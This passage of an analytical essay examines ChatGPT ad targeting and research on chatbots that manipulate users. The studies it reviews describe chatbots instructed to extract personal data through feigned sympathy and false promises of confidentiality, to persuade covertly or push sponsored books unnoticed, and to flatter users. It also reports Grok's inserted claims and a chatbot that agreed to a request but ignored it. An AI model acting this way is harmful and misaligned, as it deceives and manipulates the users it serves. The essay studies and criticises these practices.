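So far, ChatGPT has chosen ads based on the man's own words. In October, the technology news site 404 Media bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to see what else an advertiser could use to target users. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes the test. Both ads read "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats", and linked to the site's earlier report on contractors who read real conversations.

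OpenAI asked for "context hints", a description of the conversations in which an ad would be relevant, and 404 Media entered topics such as the privacy of ChatGPT chats. The advertising tool also let advertisers upload a list of people's email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target or exclude those users.

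So if the man once gave a mattress shop his email address to get a discount, the shop could put him on such a list. A supermarket could do the same with members of its loyalty programme.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it deletes the uploaded files after processing them, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that OpenAI also doesn't tell the advertiser who matched, so the tool can't be used to check whether a particular person has an account. These protections prevent a man from targeting his ex-wife, for example, but a large retailer can still target its customers.

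Cox acknowledges that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in online advertising, but finds the use of people's prompts more novel. He thinks most of ChatGPT's one billion monthly users probably don't know about the lists. They are unlikely to find out from OpenAI's help page for users, which mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but doesn't include uploaded contact details with the conversations, location and memory it says can be used to show ads. OpenAI tells advertisers more. A separate help page explains how to set up a list, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) presents "custom audiences" as a new way to reach relevant customers.

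Zach Edwards, whose company DecryptAds collects data on online advertising, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog" and hoping that users wouldn't notice. Turow's book about shops opens with the same image. Edwards is guessing at OpenAI's motives, but the targeting did expand in stages. In its February launch announcement, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August, advertisers could use custom audiences and a tracking tool that connects ads to what people do afterwards on the advertiser's site. The minimum of 25,000 may be one of the promised guardrails.

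### Advertisements inside the answer

OpenAI puts its ads in a labelled box below the answer and says that advertisers can't change what ChatGPT writes. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads. A company could instead have its chatbot recommend a product in the answer, as marketers tried to do with smart speakers.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024; revised version published in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested how people would react to ads worked into a chatbot's answers. They built a website that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's models. As a person typed, the system guessed their interests, personality and demographics, picked a product to suit the topic, and told the model to mention it subtly in the answer.

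The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Each spent about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. About a third used a chatbot without ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Clicking the link showed why the ad had appeared and what the system had guessed about the user.

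Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Another noticed that the chatbot had put Marvel in a story but thought it was just relevant. Even with the label, about half the participants noticed no ads.

People who saw the unlabelled ads rated the answers as more credible and helpful than people who saw no ads did. Nobody compared the two versions side by side, so this doesn't quite show a preference for hidden advertising. Naming a course or brand may have made the advice sound more specific. The answers with ads were probably no better, since GPT-4o gave the same kind of answers lower scores in every category when grading them on a standard set of tasks.

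When the ads were labeled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. A company that put ads inside its chatbot's answers would therefore have a reason to make the label as hard to notice as the law allowed.

Only three or four people clicked on the "Sponsored" link. Many more tried to control the ads by talking to the chatbot, asking it why it had mentioned a product or telling it to stop. This makes sense, because they had done everything else by asking. It also suggests that many users won't look for ad controls in OpenAI's settings menu. OpenAI offers an "Ask ChatGPT" option that shows the chatbot a particular ad so it can answer questions about it, but users first have to find that option in the ad's menu.

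The study shows that people can miss ads in the middle of an answer, but not whether they miss ads in a separate box underneath. It also added an ad to every answer that was even remotely relevant, which makes ads easier to notice than an occasional one would be. Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. They are warning about what the technology allows, and OpenAI says it doesn't advertise this way. If OpenAI ever broke that promise, the man in Ohio might well not notice.

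### Meta and Claude

Meta connects its chatbot to its existing advertising business. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talked to Meta AI about hiking might then see ads for boots. People could opt out only by not using Meta AI, though Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the change.

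Meta's rule on sensitive subjects is clearer than OpenAI's, though. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads, which would include a conversation with Meta AI about depression. OpenAI's published rule covers only whether ads appear next to such conversations, so the man in Ohio has no equivalent promise about how OpenAI will later use what he wrote.

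Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran a campaign just before OpenAI's launch with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." A company can still use what people tell an assistant that has no ads. In August 2025 Anthropic started asking people with personal accounts to let it train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, and of those who refused for 30 days. Similarly, paying for ChatGPT Plus removes the ads but doesn't turn off training.

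### Which part of the lesson is announced?

OpenAI argues that ads pay for a service that hundreds of millions of people use for free or cheaply. It says that the ads are labelled and don't change the answers, that advertisers never see the conversations, and that users can turn personalisation off. In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. A low dismissal rate is also hard to interpret, because people may leave ads in place if they like them, no longer notice them or think it's pointless to object.

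Critics worry less about the current ads than about what OpenAI may do to earn more from them. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that AI companies are copying social media, which makes money by watching its users and selling their attention. OpenAI's revenue goal for 2030 is 40 times its goal for 2026. More users and more countries will account for some of that growth, but OpenAI will also have a strong incentive to make each conversation worth more to advertisers. Its promises are largely voluntary, and users can't easily check whether ads affect the answers.

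I think OpenAI tells users about most of the practice. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* recorded at the launch that the ad settings include a switch labelled "Use past conversations to make the ads you see more relevant". That is far plainer than anything Turow found in a shop. Anyone who opens the settings can learn that OpenAI uses old chats to choose ads, so this much isn't hidden by Martin's definition, although plenty of people will never open them.

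The uploaded lists are a better candidate, because OpenAI explains them much more fully to advertisers than to the people on them. Its reassurances are also easier to find than the details. In its own example of an ad, OpenAI tells the user in a note underneath that chats stay private. This is true in that the advertiser can't read them, but OpenAI's system has just used the chat to pick the ad.

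OpenAI tells users that ads support free access, but tells marketers that people come to ChatGPT and explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face", and that ads can reach them as they make up their minds. ChatGPT is valuable to advertisers because people disclose so much to it. Users get no notice that confiding in an assistant is becoming a normal way for advertisers to reach them, so if they come to accept this, they will have learned to do so from using ChatGPT.

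It is still unknown whether users are learning to hand over personal data, but researchers could use the staggered rollout of ads to find out. Ads began in the United States in February and in Germany, France, Italy and Spain only at the end of August. The donors in the study of ChatGPT histories came from the same five countries. Researchers could collect new histories and compare how much free users in each country disclosed between March and August, with Plus subscribers as a check on changes in ChatGPT itself. People who were making an informed trade should have become more guarded once ChatGPT began using what they said to choose ads. If the Americans disclosed as much as before, researchers would still have to ask whether they knew their conversations were being used this way.

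## Chatbots built to draw out information or change minds

OpenAI says advertisers can't change what ChatGPT writes. Researchers have built chatbots without such limits, instructing them to collect personal details, win arguments or sell particular books. People told these chatbots more about themselves, changed their opinions and picked the promoted books, often without noticing anything odd. A beacon in a shop can't do this, because it can't ask questions or answer objections. But most of the experiments lasted a single conversation. When one team tried covert persuasion for eight weeks on people using a chatbot for their own purposes, it had almost no effect.

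### Questions that seem to belong

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three freely available language models with four sets of instructions. One set told the chatbot only to converse. The other three told it to gather personal information by asking outright, giving useful help before each question, or being sympathetic. The sympathetic version responded to people's feelings, told short stories about others in a similar position and promised confidentiality. Participants could talk about anything, and knew only that the researchers wanted to hear about their experience with a chatbot.

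Most people told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. The blunt and helpful versions collected the most information, commonly people's age, hobbies and country. The sympathetic version collected less than those two but significantly more than the ordinary one. On the largest model, 40 of the 43 people who talked to the sympathetic version disclosed something.

People were also more likely to give the sympathetic chatbot true answers. The researchers checked some of the answers against records held by Prolific, the recruitment site, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Four of them had talked to the sympathetic version and 33 to the blunt or helpful ones. People considered the sympathetic version less of a privacy risk than those two, and trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

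All three versions asked for personal information about equally often. The sympathetic one seemed safer, apparently because it usually followed up on the person's own problem, so its questions looked like part of the help. Someone who asked it for honeymoon ideas ended up explaining that their mother opposed the marriage. Another participant wanted advice about changing jobs and expected to discuss their skills, but the helpful version asked for their name and age.

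The stories may also have helped. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments going back to 2000 in which people disclosed more to a computer that had first "disclosed" something to them, though the benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. A few of Zhan's participants found the stories inauthentic. The experiment didn't test the sympathy, the stories and the promise of confidentiality separately, so any of them could account for most of the effect.

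Much of the difference may come from the other versions asking for personal details, which the ordinary chatbot rarely did. That makes the result more relevant to everyday products, because a company could make its chatbot ask questions to seem attentive and collect a lot of personal data without meaning to.

The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who filled in every field gave false information. Zhan and colleagues conclude that conversation is far better than a form at getting people to disclose. The comparison favours the chatbots, though, because they could ask many times and had usually given some help first, whereas people saw the form before they had received any help.

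Each person had one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether people become more open or more suspicious with practice. In the 2026 interview study *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, most participants said they did nothing to protect their privacy when a chatbot seemed empathetic, though a few typed instead of speaking.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

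The largest study of persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position on the issue, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

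Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers varied many features of the conversations, which lets us compare how much each one added.

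| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

As the last row shows, a chatbot can persuade people without knowing much about them. The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, but no method of personalisation added more than a point. Richer information might matter more, since the models had far less to work with than ChatGPT has after a year of someone's conversations.

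The models persuade people mostly by making many claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 16% of claims were inaccurate in the average condition, and about 30% in the most persuasive ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

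The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. This is still a problem for calibration, because people may rely on a chatbot more in the conversations where its claims are less reliable.

Human persuaders have the same incentive to pile up arguments, but they can't do it as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human opponents who included four world champion debaters. Typed conversation gives an advantage to AI, which can write several paragraphs in seconds, so a debater might do better in person.

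### Selling people a book

Selling someone a book is easier than changing their politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of ebooks to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

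The last column of the table shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
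| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to push the sponsored books. ChatGPT's labelled ads below the answer are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI put ads inside the answer, as the earlier experiment did.

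The labels and the warning had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade people made it less persuasive. The results may differ because that experiment was about public policy, where people may want to defend their opinion. Someone looking for a thriller has little reason to turn down a good one just because a publisher paid for the recommendation.

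The participants also didn't care much about their choice. Offered a dollar instead of the book, between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, but it could also mean that one book was about as good as another, since the researchers had picked the sponsored ones at random. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The man in Ohio who needs a mattress has more to lose from a bad recommendation and might compare prices elsewhere before buying.

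A chatbot may be able to promote a product without praising it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated 40 shopping decisions in which one AI asked about the buyer's needs before another chose a product. The second AI picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after one-sided ones. No human shoppers took part, so this is only a warning of what might work. But it shows how disclosure and persuasion could combine, because a shopper who answers only the questions that favour one mattress supplies reasons to buy it.

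### Telling people they are right

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike the sales instructions, it is common in ordinary models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and been told yes. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

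In the most realistic experiment in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, for example about having left someone out. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

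These figures depend heavily on which chatbots were compared. According to the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unreasonable. No group discussed their quarrel with a neutral chatbot or went without a chatbot. The difference might therefore have arisen because the critical chatbot made people feel more guilty, while the sycophantic one changed nothing. The study shows that a chatbot's verdict can sway people's judgement of their own behaviour, but not how much an ordinary chatbot would change that judgement.

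In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed everyone the same AI-written replies but told some people that a human had written them. Flattery influenced both groups about equally, so the effect isn't unique to machines. Chatbots differ from people mainly in that they are always available and, by default, agree more often.

In the university's account of the study (Stanford, 2026), Myra Cheng says she worries "that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". Such a loss would be learned through use, so testing for it would take longer than one conversation.

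In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

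But they spent just as much time with other people and were no less humble about their opinions. In a separate experiment, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests some of the effect in Cheng's study came from the critical chatbot.

These results offer only limited evidence that people learned to defer. The greater inclination to consult the sycophantic chatbot appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick reaction than a habit that grew with practice. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and it rose in both the sycophantic and neutral groups. People's intention to act on the advice did not rise, although it had risen over five days in *Tailored to you*, possibly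 because the topics changed.

Whether people want flattery seems to depend on what they are asking about. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim's chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and found that making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual led people to rate it as less useful and less enjoyable.

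Participants in that study first said which way they were leaning. After talking to a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together than those of people who decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that they would end up further apart, as they should if flattery hardens opinions. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's side than against it, but it still mentioned enough facts and objections to change some minds. Even the extra-sycophantic version did not push people further apart than deciding alone.

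Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users. They suggest that experienced users know a chatbot will flatter them and allow for it. If so, regular use taught those people roughly how much to trust a chatbot. But frequent users may have differed from the others to begin with, and flattery may be easier to discount when it concerns an investment than when it concerns a family quarrel.

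### Do ordinary chatbots do the same?

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. People noticed almost immediately. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such discreet influence would work.

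Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Then, for eight weeks, some participants' chatbot argued against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unaltered chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

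Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to create openings. People who did hear the arguments didn't move much either, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a whole conversation. The covert group had also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

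This is the best reason to doubt that the large effects in short experiments carry over to daily life. The researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained, and a less cautious company might achieve more, at a greater risk of getting caught. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

But the main obstacle in that experiment was that people seldom talk to a chatbot about politics. Elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. By contrast, someone who asks which mattress to buy has already raised the subject of shopping, and people often bring up their own lives, as the donated ChatGPT histories showed. A company that wanted to sell things or collect personal data would therefore have far more opportunities than one that wanted to change votes.

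Even people who ask for advice may not act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers recruited 450 people to enter a lottery for £97 and decide how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and the rest decided alone. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. By contrast, most of the British adults who consulted GPT-4o on personal matters said they had followed its advice. What people do with money at stake is better evidence than what they say they did weeks earlier, though one donation decision is a narrow test.

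The evidence on what commercial chatbots do now is strongest for sycophancy. Cheng's study covered 11 models, and Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' typical opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these 102 models were about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

The donated histories show that ChatGPT often steers conversations with questions and suggestions, but not that OpenAI designed these questions and suggestions to collect personal data. Researchers could send the same requests to several consumer apps and count how often each one asks for details that the answer doesn't need. To find out whether the questions cause people to disclose more, a company would have to remove them for a random group of users and compare what both groups reveal unprompted over the following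 months. Chatbots from outside developers need checking too, since OpenAI's store alone has more than three million customised ones, and Zhan and colleagues needed only written instructions to make theirs.

Sponsored answers would be easier to detect from outside. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after a brand starts advertising, and check whether the brand appears more often in the answers. They would need to use the same apps as shoppers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI product recommendations has relied on researchers' own questions and on companies' programming interfaces (APIs), where answers may differ from those shoppers see.

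## How getting used to a watchful shop differs from getting used to a persuasive chatbot

A shop that tracks its customers collects information mostly by watching them, while a chatbot collects it mostly from what people tell it and also replies to them. Parts of Turow's argument about shops apply poorly to a system that can ask a follow-up question or talk someone out of a doubt.

| | Loyalty card | Phone beacon | ChatGPT, free plan |
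|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the flow of data | The customer, by scanning the card | The shop, when a phone comes near | The user, by typing, and then often ChatGPT, by asking |
| Observed or told | Observed, once the customer identifies herself | Observed | Told |
| What comes back | A discount | Sometimes a coupon | An answer, often shaped by what the user said |
| Whether the user notices | Notices the card, but rarely the profile | Usually not | Notices the conversation, but may miss the memory and the ad matching |
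| How refusal works | Pay full price | Turn off Bluetooth or delete the app, if she knows about it | Leave details out, use Temporary Chat, change settings, pay or stop |
| Whether it can answer a doubt | No, though staff can | No | Yes, at once, though not always accurately |

### One pregnancy in two settings

Suppose a woman is nine weeks pregnant and has told only her partner. At the supermarket she scans her loyalty card and buys vitamins and toiletries. The chain's software compares her shopping with that of earlier customers, rates her as likely to be pregnant and sends her a coupon for nappies, much as Target reportedly did. That evening she has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen, mentioning that she is nine weeks pregnant.

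If privacy meant secrecy, the chatbot would be the bigger problem, because she told the chatbot outright what the supermarket has only guessed. But she accepted both companies' terms, so neither would be a problem if privacy meant consent.

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, rejects both views. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, listed shopper cards among the everyday things about which people had unsettled intuitions. Judging a flow of information requires specifying five things: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. A change in any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity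 Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that ten people who see inside your shopping trolley on ten occasions are not equivalent to one company that records it every time.

Nissenbaum argues that holding purchase records legitimately does not entitle a company to use whatever it can work out from them, though companies often reason that it does. In her example, the Target case, pregnancy is a different kind of information from a vitamin purchase and has its own norms. If those norms let a shop learn of a pregnancy only when the customer mentions it, the shop breaks them by calculating it from her purchases. Nissenbaum even suggests that the stricter rules for sensitive information could extend to ordinary purchases that reveal it, so companies would have to handle those purchases more carefully.

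The woman told the chatbot about her pregnancy herself, with good reason, since doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy. But it is unclear which norms apply, because telling a chatbot is a bit like telling a doctor, asking a friend and typing into a search engine. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call such a gap in the norms a "lacuna". When norms are missing or breached, they ask who gains and loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

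The last question is the most useful here. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. Likewise, a woman who expects the chatbot's owner to use her pregnancy to sell her prams may not mention it next time, and the chatbot may then tell her that ibuprofen is fine. Using the pregnancy to answer a later question about heartburn would serve the purpose she mentioned it for. The case is less clear if the chatbot remembers the pregnancy and brings it up while she is drafting an email to her manager about the autumn rota. The user and the company are the same, but a fact from a health conversation has turned up in a work one.

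The supermarket does something wrong when it works out that a customer is pregnant, but the chatbot company does nothing wrong when a user tells it she is, though it may do something wrong later. OpenAI keeps ads out of health conversations but has not made clear whether those conversations can influence the ads it shows in others.

One practical advantage of the chatbot is that she can correct it by telling it, and can delete what it has saved. If the supermarket guessed wrong, or if she loses the pregnancy, baby coupons may keep arriving and she may not know whom to tell.

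It is uncertain whether most people judge these things as Nissenbaum does. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, ChatGPT users each judged 30 scenarios. Their judgements did not detectably depend on whether their conversations went to a hospital or a big technology company, or on whether the purpose was research or advertising. This fits poorly with Nissenbaum's theory, in which the recipient matters a great deal, though she cites two large earlier studies in which people did respond to all five conditions. The scenarios were also limited, because all of them involved sharing the conversations with another organisation and none described a chatbot company using what it already had. Respondents may have objected to that sharing whoever the recipient was.

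### What if everyone gets used to it?

Contextual integrity compares new practices with people's existing expectations, which a hidden curriculum would change. Diamantis (2025) makes this objection in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, under the heading "A Frog in Hot Water". If a company changes its practices slowly enough, each step looks close to normal and then becomes the standard for judging the next. Nissenbaum acknowledged in *Privacy in Context* that her framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

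Nissenbaum's answer is to look beyond current norms to the purposes of the setting. People might get used to seeing pram adverts after asking about ibuprofen, but the adverts would still give some of them a reason not to mention a pregnancy. Diamantis, a law professor, replies that judges would find such purposes too vague, and that companies could afford lawyers to argue for whichever comparison suited them. Nissenbaum has compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. But Diamantis had to show a driving licence to get his son a library card, so Google could use the same comparison to justify demanding identification. A chatbot company could present its product as a kind of doctor when it wants a medical history, and as a search engine when it wants to sell advertising.

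The purposes of the setting seem clear enough to settle the pregnancy case, but they are less help in deciding whether a chat about gardening may lead to an advert for seeds. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, describe a proposal by Noah Apthorpe to also ask whether a use of data is necessary. The chatbot needs information about the pregnancy to answer the question about ibuprofen, but using it to sell a pram is unnecessary, however used to the adverts people become. Apthorpe warns that companies can get round this test too, by defining their purpose broadly.

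### Learning to give and learning to believe

A shopper can get 50p off nappies in exchange for her data even if she distrusts everything the supermarket tells her, so a shop mainly needs people to learn to give data. A chatbot that offers advice works best for people who give it data and also believe its answers, because someone who distrusts everything it says gains little by confiding in it.

These lessons could reinforce each other. The woman gives the chatbot more detail, gets an answer that fits her better, trusts that answer more, and tells the chatbot more next time. Closeness and disclosure both rose in *Tailored to you*, which fits such a cycle, but the researchers say the study can't show whether one caused the other.

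Shops also need their customers to believe them to some extent. Turow describes retailers combining tracking with "soothing brand images", and a shopper has to believe that a personal offer is a good one. But she can compare the price with another shop's, which is easier than checking a chatbot's advice about a medicine.

People also seem to feel differently about watchful shops and persuasive chatbots. In a 2016 essay, Turow predicted that shoppers would feel uneasy about what stores knew even as they learned to share more, and in his surveys he mostly found people who were resigned to data collection but still disliked it. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a survey of 598 people in which Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi found that people with more digital resignation considered it *less* appropriate for organisations to receive what an AI had inferred about someone.

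Chatbot users may become comfortable with the assistant without becoming comfortable with the company. In the survey of ChatGPT users, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that disabled people who use AI assistants had detailed views about what was appropriate to tell the assistant, but much sparser views about the company behind it. Alice Marwick, research director at Data & Society, describes a similar gap in CAPTivated's podcast interview *AI is Not Inevitable with Alice Marwick*. She says a chatbot gives off "private vibes" but lacks the legal protections of a conversation with a therapist. Shoppers are unlikely to feel close to a loyalty card, so they have less reason to set aside their dislike of tracking.

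### When the answer depends on the disclosure

A supermarket asks for data in exchange for a discount it could give to anyone, but the chatbot cannot give the woman a safe answer about ibuprofen without information about whether she is pregnant.

This makes the usual privacy advice, to share less, riskier to follow. A shopper who leaves her loyalty card at home pays a little extra, but a patient who doesn't mention her pregnancy to a chatbot may take the wrong medicine. Unnecessary disclosure also becomes harder to notice, because people put relevant and irrelevant details in the same message. The patient's other medicines may affect the answer, but her name and her partner's doubts about the baby do not.

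A company can truthfully tell users that more information sometimes produces a better answer, but users may conclude that more is always better. In *Tailored to you*, perceived usefulness grew no faster among people whose chatbot had a memory or a profile than among people whose chatbot started from nothing each day. These conversations were about relationships, and personal details may well matter more for questions about medicines. Still, the result suggests that a few facts given in the current conversation often provide most of the benefit of sharing personal information.

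### A system that can speak for itself

A woman who worries about a beacon has to look elsewhere for information. If she worries about a chatbot, she can ask it, "Is it safe to tell you this?" The answer comes from the product she isn't sure she can trust, and it may affect what she says next.

Such answers can be wrong. Marwick once asked ChatGPT to stop suggesting further tasks at the end of its replies. It agreed but kept suggesting them. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a chatbot's promise is weak evidence of how it will behave. Zhan and colleagues built a sympathetic chatbot to extract personal information, and the same applies to its promise of confidentiality.

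A chatbot can also create the wrong expectations without making a false claim. If it sounds like a careful nurse, people may tell it what they would tell a nurse, though its owner follows the rules of an advertising business. Apthorpe calls it "context gaming" when companies shape users' expectations so that a questionable use of data seems acceptable.

The way a company designs a chatbot can affect what people think of chatbots in general, and not always for the better. After five days, people in *Tailored to you* who had used a personalised version were slightly less inclined than the others to find it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, by 0.15 to 0.22 points. Perhaps something about those versions put them off.

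An honest chatbot could use the same ability to inform people. It could explain how deletion works when someone asks, which would probably help more than a privacy policy. Researchers could test this by letting some users ask the chatbot about its data practices and giving others the written policy, then checking which group understood the practices better.

### How the cases do on the five tests

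The table shows the results of the five tests for a hidden curriculum in each case. "Not measured" means that the main evidence does not address the test, so that entry counts neither for nor against a hidden curriculum.

| Case | Behaviour changes with repeated use | View of what is acceptable changes | Lesson is unannounced | Goes beyond what informed people endorse | Carries over to other settings |
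|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty cards and store tracking | Anecdotes only | Not measured | Partly, since shops advertise the reward more than the data use | Not measured | One anecdote, about Turow himself |
| Surveys of resignation | Not measured in the US surveys | No clear shift towards approval | Not measured | Often, since fewer took the discount once told what the shop would infer | Not measured |
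| Consent boxes and warnings | Yes, refusals of risky apps fell from 87% to 55% | Not measured over time, but concern was high at the end | Yes | Probably, since students approved permissions that worried them | Yes, to a similar-looking box in the same session |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Unclear, since heavier use could explain the rise | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
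| Five-day chatbot experiment | Disclosure rose slightly, but the topics changed | Yes, by 0.74 points, without an AI-free comparison group | Yes | Little sign of regret | Not measured |
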